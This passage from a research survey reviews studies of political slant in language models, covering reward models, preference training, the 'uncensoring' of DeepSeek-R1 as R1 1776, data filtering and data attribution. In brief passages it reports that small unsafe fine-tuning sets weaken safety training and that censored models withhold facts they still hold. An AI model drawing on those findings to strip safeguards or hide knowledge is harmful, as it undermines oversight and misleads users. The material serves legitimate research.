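In an early study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared four base models with five that developers had adapted using human feedback. The nine models came from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and had 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, summarise the study as finding that base models tended to start further right and moved left after this training.

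Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that preference-trained models moved left, but the pattern was not uniform. Fulay and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models give right-leaning answers on some topics, and Bhatia and colleagues cite it as evidence that preference training moves models towards the user's beliefs.

Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the shift came from the workers who produce the training data. According to Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Santurkar's team suggested that these workers tend to be young, well educated and liberal. The comparison could not test this. It also could not show which stage of training caused the shift, because the adapted models had been through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. These models are now several generations old, and the companies did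 not publish how many of the judgements concerned politics.

Fulay and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, then scored them with three public reward models. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, though the models also differed in their training data.

### Reward models trained only on truthfulness

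A political lean in those reward models could reflect the raters' politics. To remove that influence, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from Pythia base models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and used four datasets: science questions, claims about people and things from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning political statements higher, and larger models usually leaned further left.

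Political content in the datasets probably isn't the cause. Fulay and colleagues found it in about 2% of the misconception questions and less than 1% of the other data, and removed it before training.

Style might also explain the lean. For example, if false statements and conservative statements both contained more negations, a reward model might give both lower scores. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on the 4,000 generated statements, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its scores were not clearly related to those of the larger models.

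The results by topic do not fit well with another possible explanation, that some left-leaning statements are more accurate because disputes about topics such as climate change involve scientific facts. The truthfulness-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, which is mostly a question of values, and no further left on climate change than on most topics. They leaned right on taxation and the death penalty.

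The lean may instead come from pretraining, where a base model learns which statements often appear together and in what kind of source. If left-leaning claims resemble the scientific and reference text that supplies many of the true examples, training on truthfulness could raise their scores too. A control reward model trained on the same statements with shuffled labels would help to test this. The result is also uncertain because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements for both sides and may have made the left-leaning ones more persuasive.

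Christian and colleagues provide separate evidence that reward models keep values from their base models. They compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama-based reward model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based one scored variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The Llama versions generally gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. The base models showed the same difference before any preference training.

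The researchers then built their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, training both on the same comparisons, in amounts from 13,000 to 106,000. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference between the two, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Most of these general comparisons presumably had little to do with achievement or relationships, so the figure does not show how many comparisons about a particular value would be enough. The study did not test political positions, and neither team trained an assistant to see how far these leans would carry over into its answers.

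### Ordinary preference data and opposed pairs

Bhatia and colleagues tracked when models' positions changed during post-training. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer took a supporting, opposing or neutral stance on the topic.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large and fast effect. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on real ChatGPT conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, almost all of it in the first tenth of training. The researchers then applied three preference methods to the fine-tuned models, using two popular public datasets. Some positions shifted considerably, although the researchers concluded that positions barely moved. On climate change, the probability of a supportive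 answer rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 points with reinforcement learning and 27 points with SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

Both datasets contain answers on political subjects, but the better and worse answers to a question usually take similar positions and differ in tone, length or style.

To create a clear contrast, Bhatia and colleagues took 9,453 prompts and had Qwen2.5 72B write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on immigration depended almost entirely on the method:

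| Method | Change in probability of a supportive answer |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 0 points |
| SimPO | +15 points |
| DPO | +53 points |

When the researchers marked answers opposing immigration as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward them, because the model had started with a low probability of giving such answers. The researchers attribute the reinforcement learning result to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts.

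For DPO, they report that a smaller β kept the model closer to its starting point. The loss suggests the opposite, because with a smaller β the probabilities must change more to satisfy the same comparison. This discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about applying the 53-point figure to other settings.

### Deliberate shifts with political pairs

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used preference pairs specifically to give models a political position. It built the pairs from posts on Truth Social, a conservative network, and on left-leaning Reddit forums. Llama 3 70B turned each post into an instruction and wrote two opposing answers to it. One right-leaning example is a question about how the assistant checks its sources. The preferred answer cites the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one cites the *New York Times* and the BBC.

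Agiza and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on either a right-leaning set of 2,800 preference pairs or a left-leaning set of 2,300. They updated the model once for every 64 pairs, so one pass over the larger set took only about 44 updates. The models moved in the intended direction, both on the Political Compass Test and when GPT-4 scored their answers to direct questions about parties and politicians. The researchers present the shifts as graphs, which makes their size hard to compare with other results.

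They also fine-tuned models on 9,000 right-leaning or 11,000 left-leaning posts, each paired with a generated instruction. This shifted the models too, but the answers were less coherent. The comparison does not show that preference pairs work better than ordinary examples, because a large model wrote the pairs and social media users wrote the posts.

Weeber and colleagues used more examples and tested whether the shift carried over to other languages. They took 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning statements from English-language party manifestos and asked the model whether it agreed with each. For the left-leaning version, they treated agreement with left-wing statements and disagreement with right-wing ones as the better answers. They used each statement twice, reversing the order of the answer options the second time, which made 20,000 examples.

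After DPO, Phi-3.5 (about 3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B moved in the intended direction on most of the eight policy issues tested. They moved almost as far in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English. Llama's answers differed significantly between languages on only one issue, the welfare state, after right-leaning training. However, Weeber and colleagues tested only well-resourced Western European languages, in which models may share more of what they learn. Scripted Chinese news had a much weaker effect in most other languages.

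Training on twenty thousand examples of agreeing and disagreeing changed the models' answers to similar questions more than the arguments they made in free writing. When the researchers asked for short opinion pieces, most of the models still leaned left after right-leaning training, though less than before.

The relevance of the examples also mattered. Weeber and colleagues built a second dataset of the same size, choosing statements by a general left–right score instead of by their position on the eight issues. It produced a weaker shift, probably because many of its statements were about other subjects.

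Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, wanted a model that could give the view of any Swiss party on request. Their 92,986 training examples came from comments that parliamentary candidates had written on 203 political questions for a voting-advice website. The prompt named a party, the preferred answer was a comment by one of its candidates, and the rejected answer was a comment on the same question by a candidate from another party.

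The researchers trained Llama 3 8B with ORPO, which adds a comparison between the two answers to the ordinary fine-tuning loss. On a scale where 1 means that generated comments closely resemble real ones, this model scored 0.64, compared with 0.38 after fine-tuning without the comparison and 0.24 for ChatGPT. DPO and reinforcement learning gave poor results, though the researchers did not tune either method.

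Most of these examples taught the model to tell parties apart, and one party's preferred answer could be another's rejected answer. The study therefore does not show how many examples are needed to change a model's default position. The difference between its figure of 92,986 and PoliTune's 2,800 is not evidence that the Swiss model was harder to shift.

### Rewarding equal treatment

Judgements can also reduce a slant. Phan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3 14B treat opposing political subjects alike. They started with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, kept about 500 topics with a clear left–right divide, and wrote two sets of 500 prompts.

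Prompts in one set asked the model to describe a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a subtly left-leaning and a subtly right-leaning description. The same model then acted as judge and placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), using the two descriptions as reference points. It also rated how helpful the answer was. The reward was the product of two numbers:

- 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a slight lean and 1 for a strong one
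- 3 for a helpful answer, 1 for an evasive one and 0 for a useless one

A balanced and helpful answer earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one 4, and a helpful but strongly slanted one 3. If the reward hadn't depended on helpfulness, the model could have earned the full reward by avoiding the question.

The other set contained questions about how good or bad a particular left- or right-wing position, policy or person was. For these, the judge rewarded direct help and penalised refusals, whichever side the request favoured. Training on these prompts alone would have encouraged the model to adopt whatever slant the user asked for.

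Phan and colleagues tested the model on 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with GPT-5.5 as judge. They also used Anthropic's test of even-handedness and a set of choices between American policy proposals.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing of paired subjects | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Consistent helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | 82% | 98% |
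| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |
| Left–right position of policy choices | −8.1 | −5.0 |

On the last scale, simulated versions of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump score −11.4 and 9.7. The training did not reward any policy position, so the move towards the centre is a side effect. The model also weighed the lives of people of different races, religions and political views more equally after training.

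One drawback may be that the model became more willing to write one-sided text. Many of the test prompts are requests to argue that a subject is good or bad, and some include "Don't hold back!" A model can treat both sides equally by writing propaganda for either on request. The framing score was also lower, at 45.2%, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge.

Instructions alone did not have the same effect. The even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website raised Claude Opus 4.7's consistent framing from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered its consistent helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%.

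In this method, the model that writes the reference descriptions determines what counts as balanced. If its left-leaning descriptions were milder than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint between them would lie right of centre, and training would move the model being trained there. Of the four models the researchers compared for writing the descriptions, Gemini wrote clearly contrasting pairs for 97.6% of topics, but GPT-5.5 did so for only 44.6%. The topics were American or broadly Western, and every test was a single question and answer.

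The 1,000 prompts contain no answers to imitate, so they are not equivalent to 1,000 documents or fine-tuning examples. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt and the judge scores them all. With 16 answers per prompt, the number used for OLMo 2 1B, one pass would produce 16,000 scores. The judge is a much larger model, and its scores also draw on what it learned about politics in its own training. The prompt count does not include that training text.

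## How well a slant or behaviour can be removed by further training

Phan and colleagues made Qwen3 14B much more even-handed with 1,000 prompts, but they tested only its answers. A slant that has disappeared from a model's answers may still be present in its parameters and come back later. The amount of data needed to remove a slant therefore depends on what counts as removal. Three outcomes are easy to confuse:

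- The behaviour no longer shows in tests, but the model could still produce it, and a little further training would bring it back.
- The behaviour shows only in some contexts, for example in one language.
- The underlying knowledge is gone, so the model would have to learn it again almost from nothing.

In the simplified model of fine-tuning described earlier, raising the probability of a conservative answer from 10% to 90% takes as many examples as lowering it back to 10%. In a real language model the two numbers may differ, because pretraining has already made some answers more likely than others. The experiments with political fine-tuning data did not measure how many examples it takes to reverse a shift, since they started from models that nobody had deliberately shifted.

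### Whether post-training teaches or selects

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which already learned style and format to use with people. If that is right, post-training should need only a small number of examples.

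"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts, and tended to prefer them to answers from the same Llama model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In further tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, more varied questions and better answers improved the results, but more examples alone did not clearly help. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model declining a harmful request, yet the 65-billion-parameter model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts.

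These judges may have been rewarding style, which is easy to teach according to the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) instead used tasks with correct answers. Training on 1,000 mathematics problems, or on 1,000 multi-step reasoning questions, gave far better results on those tasks than training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. Post-training can therefore change more than style, although the mathematics problems may only have made the model use methods from pretraining more reliably, without teaching it any new mathematics.

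Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and that abilities that seem to have disappeared can return after a little more training.

The idea of selection fits the political experiments well. If a few dozen answers can shift a model because it can already produce both sides' arguments, a few dozen opposing answers might shift it back. Neither round of training would delete the arguments, and the models that Dierking and colleagues trained could still lean towards the other side on request.

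### The tendency to drift back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training is easier to undo than to do. They call this property elasticity and explain it by comparing training to data compression. A model that predicts a text well can be used to store that text in fewer bits, so reducing the loss is the same as compressing the training data better. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it reduces the total compressed size most by favouring the pretraining data, which is far larger than the post-training data.

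Suppose a model has learned from a large set D₁ and a small set D₂, and then receives a little new data. Ji and colleagues derive that the change Δ in how well the model fits each set is inversely proportional to the size of the set:

$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the post-training data, further training should worsen the model's fit to the post-training data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the post-training data to a soft one, joined end to end. Pulling on the pair mostly stretches the soft spring.

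The derivation treats all the data as if the model compressed it together, so it ignores the order of training, which matters in practice because text added late has a strong effect. The derivation also relies on an assumption about how often different texts occur, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge as the theory's main limitation. The planted product preferences are another difficulty for the theory, because they came from pretraining yet mostly faded during ordinary fine-tuning.

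The researchers looked for elasticity in two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets, saving a copy of each model after each third of the data. They collected every copy's answers to new questions, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and earlier copies on later copies' answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when later copies were trained on earlier copies' answers, although the gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229).

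A lower loss is indirect evidence that a model returns more easily to an earlier state, because the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If the earlier copies wrote simpler or more repetitive answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss anyway.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, followed by between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. They then gave the models the opening words of other reviews and counted how many of the continuations were positive. As the number of negative reviews increased, the share of positive continuations fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The models trained on the largest number of positive reviews started with the highest share but ended with the lowest. The same thing happened when the researchers used safe and unsafe conversations instead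 of reviews, so small fine-tuning sets can weaken a model's safety training.

The simplified model of fine-tuning predicts that any one-sided training will produce a fast drop that slows down, so this curve doesn't prove elasticity. But the simplified model can't explain why the most positive language models ended lowest. It predicts that if two copies receive the same negative examples, the one that starts higher can never fall below the other. So something other than the current probability of a positive answer must affect how far a language model falls.

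In a comparison of Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the larger models lost the trained behaviour faster at first and then more slowly. TinyLlama versions with more pretraining, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, showed the same pattern. If these trends continued, current models would be especially quick to lose a behaviour added in post-training. However, the largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters, and the largest amount of pretraining was only 50% more than the smallest.

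None of this work concerned politics. If its findings also hold for political slant, a model should return most easily to the slant it had after pretraining. Making a left-leaning base model neutral would then take more data than making it left-leaning again. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, mixing in general data weakened a rightward shift more than a leftward one, which is consistent with this.

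### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, made the best-known public attempt to train away a political behaviour. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The original R1 often avoided questions about subjects censored in China or answered with the Communist Party's position.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and built a classifier to recognise them in several languages. The company used the classifier to pick out 40,000 user prompts, an average of about 130 per topic. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity then fine-tuned the model on curated pairs of questions and answers.

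Perplexity reports that it tested its model *R1 1776* on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity calls the model "fully 'uncensored'" and says it performs as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

Independent tests in Chinese gave different results. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found that the free version of R1 1776 handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. When asked about Taiwan in Chinese, it still answered that the island had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. It also answered that the Chinese government had done an excellent job in Xinjiang. These individual examples don't show how often such answers occurred.

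A developer known as xlr8harder got a similar result with 50 requests for text critical of the Chinese government, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article. R1 1776 refused many of the requests when they were in Chinese. The developer suggested that the new training had not fully carried over to Chinese, in which much of the available political text is already censored. Claude translated the requests, and xlr8harder could not check the translations.

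Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an American model, was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English, and several American models favour the Chinese government when answering in Chinese. Some of R1 1776's remaining slant may therefore come from Chinese pretraining text, and could remain even if Perplexity removed all the censorship that DeepSeek trained into R1. A small number of Chinese prompts among the 40,000 could explain the result equally well, but the number is unclear.

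Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1 1776, which descends from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. That imitation training used about 800,000 samples, according to *R1dacted* (2025). At full precision, R1 1776 refused none of the politically sensitive topics. A copy that stored each parameter in only 8 bits, a common way to save memory, refused ten groups of topics in line with Chinese censorship.

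Rounding the parameters adds no training data, so the copy can't have relearned these refusals. Perplexity's training may have only slightly outweighed the old behaviour, so that small rounding errors were enough to bring it back. But the problem was gone by 8 April 2025, so someone may instead have made a mistake when preparing that copy.

### Refusals and framing

Microsoft also retrained R1, with far more data. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics with reported biases, plus 110,000 safety examples. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the retrained model responded to 99.3% of prompts on blocked topics, the same rate as R1 1776. This was 2.2 times the rate of the original R1, so the original must have responded to about 45%.

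Using nearly nine times as many examples on censored topics as Perplexity's 40,000 therefore brought no visible gain. But both models scored close to 100%, so this test could hardly have shown one. The test also measured whether a model responds, and a model can respond to every question and still give a one-sided account.

Colville, Yang and colleagues found in *Guided Intelligence* that versions of DeepSeek that developers had altered to stop refusing answered questions about censored subjects, but still selected and framed the facts in officially approved ways. Official framing probably takes more varied data to change than refusal does, because it depends on thousands of separate choices about what to mention, whereas refusal is a narrow behaviour that looks much the same on every topic.

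The researchers also tested products that companies outside China had built on Chinese models. NurAI, a Malaysian assistant based on DeepSeek V3, gave balanced answers to some sensitive questions in English but seemed to revert to its original training when questioned in Chinese or when a question contained a typing error. Abeja, a Japanese company, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The model acknowledged Japan's control of a group of disputed islands when the researchers used their Japanese name, Senkaku, but claimed them for China when the researchers added the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

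The two companies may not have set out to remove every official position, so these cases are not failures in the same sense as R1 1776. They show that a test can easily miss a behaviour that depends on context. For example, a developer who tested Abeja's model only with the Japanese name would have found nothing wrong.

DeepSeek's own later training moved its models the other way. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) describes a test in which SpeechMap.ai, a non-profit group, asked successive models 50 sensitive questions about China. The table gives the share of questions each model answered completely in Chinese.

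| Model | Released | Complete answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 2% |

The last figure comes from a single question. In English, the newest model remained fairly open, slightly more so than the original R1. DeepSeek may have intended this difference between languages. We don't know how much data DeepSeek used, so we can't say whether adding the censorship took more or fewer examples than Perplexity used to reduce it.

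A censored model may still contain the facts it leaves out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* covers DeepSeek-R1-0528 and two other heavily censored Chinese models, which all scored below 30% for honesty. The study found that they could give considerably more truthful answers without any retraining, so much of the missing information must still have been in their parameters.

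### Leaving data out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tested a different approach: keeping a model from learning something in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For some of the models, they first filtered out text about biology that someone could misuse. They measured the result with harmless questions about related technical knowledge.

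The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged midtraining documents and kept those that looked harmless, so only 4.96% were removed. The researchers replaced the removed documents with other text, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

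The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer options, but showed no measurable loss of general ability. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing subject, the models resisted learning it through 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added in post-training typically fail within several hundred steps. Even training unrelated to biology quickly undid one of the post-training methods tested for comparison, but it did not affect the filtered models.

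This is much stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a refusal is. If the filtered models had learned the subject and merely stopped showing it, training on a small amount of relevant text should have brought that knowledge back. They could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so a model that has never learned a claim can repeat it after finding it with a search tool.

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model would need to train it again from scratch. The amounts of data involved in filtering and retraining are hard to compare. The removed pretraining documents held about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length, but many were probably harmless pages that happened to contain two listed terms. Retraining R1 took only 40,000 prompts, though it left part of the behaviour in place.

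O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the knowledge by adding documents with false versions of the biology to midtraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and further training on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the documents gave no consistent false account because each was rewritten separately. In *Believe It or Not*, where models did adopt the planted claims, all the documents described the same invented world.

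### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering has worked less well against general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which developers removed toxic and other harmful text before training. Even after safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies that don't depend on specific knowledge. The weak effect of filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this.

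Slant can involve precise knowledge or a tendency. A false claim about the result of a local vote is precise knowledge, and if a developer removed every document that made the claim, the model would probably have no reason to assert it. A preference for higher taxes is a tendency, and it can arise from many kinds of text, including articles about poverty or public services that never mention tax rates.

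About 5.4% of documents in the open pretraining corpora were labelled political, less than the 8.42% that O'Brien and colleagues removed without measurable harm, so the amount of text would not be the main obstacle to filtering out politics. But a model trained without those documents might know little about politics and still pick up a lean from the remaining text. Removing only one side's documents would require identifying them. A list of technical terms would not identify them, and language models miss much of the left-leaning text.

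## Tracing a behaviour back to the data that caused it

A developer can try to find out which documents changed the model's answers, instead of sorting documents by their apparent politics. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour, whatever the example is about. If the estimates are accurate, deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining the model should weaken the behaviour. This has worked for some behaviours, but it failed in the study that came closest to testing it on political slant.

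### What attribution estimates

Attribution asks how a model would have turned out with different data. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, express this as a formula. For a training set S and any group A of examples in it, the effect of A on a test text x is

$$\delta_x(A) = F_x(S) - F_x(S \setminus A)$$

Here F_x(S) is the model's loss on x after training on the whole set S, and F_x(S∖A) is its loss after training on everything in S except the examples in A. If x is a left-leaning answer and δ is negative, the examples in A made that answer more probable.

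The only exact way to measure δ is to train the model again without A. Doing this for each of Olmo 3's 2.27 million fine-tuning examples would take 2.27 million training runs. Most methods therefore estimate the effect of each example separately and assume that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. This assumption fails when many examples teach the same thing, as a later case shows.

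### Influence functions

The standard estimate, which comes from statistics, is the influence function. It predicts what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it as

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The terms are:

- z is the training example, and θ stands for the model's parameters after training.
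- f is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the average log-probability of a set of left-leaning answers. Its gradient, ∇f, shows how much f would rise with a small increase in each parameter.
- L is the model's loss on the example, and ∇L is the gradient of that loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse gives more weight to changes that the rest of the training data does little to resist.

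A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the behaviour. Suppose a model has one parameter, and raising it by one unit raises f by 2 and lowers the example's loss by 3. If the curvature is 6, the score is −2 × (1/6) × (−3) = 1. Deleting the example from a set of 1,000 lowers its weight by 1/1,000, so f should fall by about 0.001.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it, most often with a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer of the network separately. The formula also assumes that training has fully converged and that the change in the data is tiny. Dagli and colleagues point out that the training of large models violates the first assumption, and deleting a tenth of the data fits the second poorly.

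### Cheaper scores and the retraining test

One shortcut is to leave out the Hessian and compare the two gradients directly. An example then scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in the direction that strengthens the behaviour.

Other methods use the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a direction v in these numbers that represents a concept such as malice. They estimate each example's influence on the model's activity along v, then simplify the calculation in steps. One simplified score is

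$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

where a(x, y) is the activation for question x with the training answer y, and y′ is the model's own answer before training. An example scores highly if its answer expresses the concept more strongly than the model's own answer would. The simplest version drops the second term, so the model does not have to write any answers.

| Method | What the score measures | Time for 1,000 examples |
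|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Predicted effect on chosen answers | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | Predicted effect on activity along v | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Training answer compared with the model's own answer, along v | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Training answer alone, along v | 57 seconds |

The times for the two slower methods do not include preparing the Hessian.

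Asking a language model to read and rate each example requires no access to the trained model. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on several tasks. No method was best on every task, and simple classifiers sometimes matched or beat attribution methods.

Researchers usually check all these scores by retraining the model. They delete the highest-scoring examples, train again with the same settings, and compare the result with that of deleting the same number of examples at random. They need the random comparison because a smaller training set can weaken a behaviour by itself.

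### Filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data

Rosser and Lee (2026) ran this test on ordinary fine-tuning data in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They started with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after midtraining. To save money, they trained it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data for the reasoning version.

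They looked for behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning than before and chose seven:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Each behaviour had 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. The researchers ranked all 25,000 training examples for each behaviour using EK-FAC, a probe, several activation methods and Gemini 3 Flash as a language-model judge. They deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model.

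For every behaviour except refusal, deleting the top-ranked examples generally reduced the behaviour no more than deleting random ones. The probe seemed to succeed with ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed to turn the model into an assistant at all, so the model also scored low on the other behaviours. It is especially surprising that deleting the 10% of examples ranked highest for validating feelings did not reduce that behaviour, because only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern".

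To check that the methods could work, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture causes emergent misalignment. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete.

| Method | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 1,942 | 6.1% |
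| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 0 | 0% |

The judge and the probe therefore worked well when the cause was a distinct half of the data. In the main experiment, the judge may have been handicapped by its instructions to ignore each example's topic and look for general patterns such as deference and hedging, which is an odd way to look for liberal answers. But the same instructions worked in the control, and the probe did not use them.

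### Behaviours that were already there

In another experiment, the researchers trained the midtrained model only on programming problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway, including the liberal lean, though the tendencies to use bold type and validate feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase. When the researchers expanded the programming set to include the examples ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned.

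Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that midtraining had already taught the model to play an assistant with most of these traits, so fine-tuning on almost any assistant data would make it play that role more consistently. They tested this by taking the model before fine-tuning and starting its reasoning with the word "Okay", which is how its reasoning as an assistant often begins. This alone moved its behaviour towards that of the fine-tuned model, and fully matched it on some traits. It had no effect on refusal, which the model apparently had to learn in fine-tuning.

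The researchers also repeated part of the work on a version of Olmo 3 without midtraining, which needed four times as much fine-tuning to become a coherent assistant. They tested two behaviours, presenting both sides and validating feelings. Filtering worked somewhat better, particularly for validating feelings, but models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants.

The study's main weakness is the quality of its model. The low-budget fine-tuned version gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. With 100 questions per behaviour and about half the answers unusable, the tests could easily have missed small effects. They did detect the effect on refusal, so they would probably have detected a similarly large effect on the liberal lean.

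In the comments, one reader thought the title was misleading, and an author agreed that the work was not relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another reader pointed out that Olmo's midtraining data closely resembles its fine-tuning data, which meant much of the teaching had happened before fine-tuning. The author agreed and said this was why they had repeated key experiments without midtraining.

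A third reader compared the result with "phantom transfer", in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for Catholicism, even after researchers delete every example that seems to carry it. The reader suspected that signs of a persona are spread through all the text in ways nobody can interpret. The author thought the examples in phantom transfer differ slightly in meaning, and an expert on Catholicism could spot a faint preference in each. Either way, deleting the most obvious examples would leave most of the signal behind.

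The most specific challenge was to the result on bold type. Rosser and Lee had found that removing bold markers from training examples did not reduce the model's use of bold. A reader's quick replication, done with Claude, suggested that removing the markers from the right examples does reduce it. The replication also found that the midtrained model already used bold 69% of the time, compared with 29% in the original study, though different test questions may explain the difference. The bold result is therefore less secure than the others.

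### Why adding can be easy and removing hard

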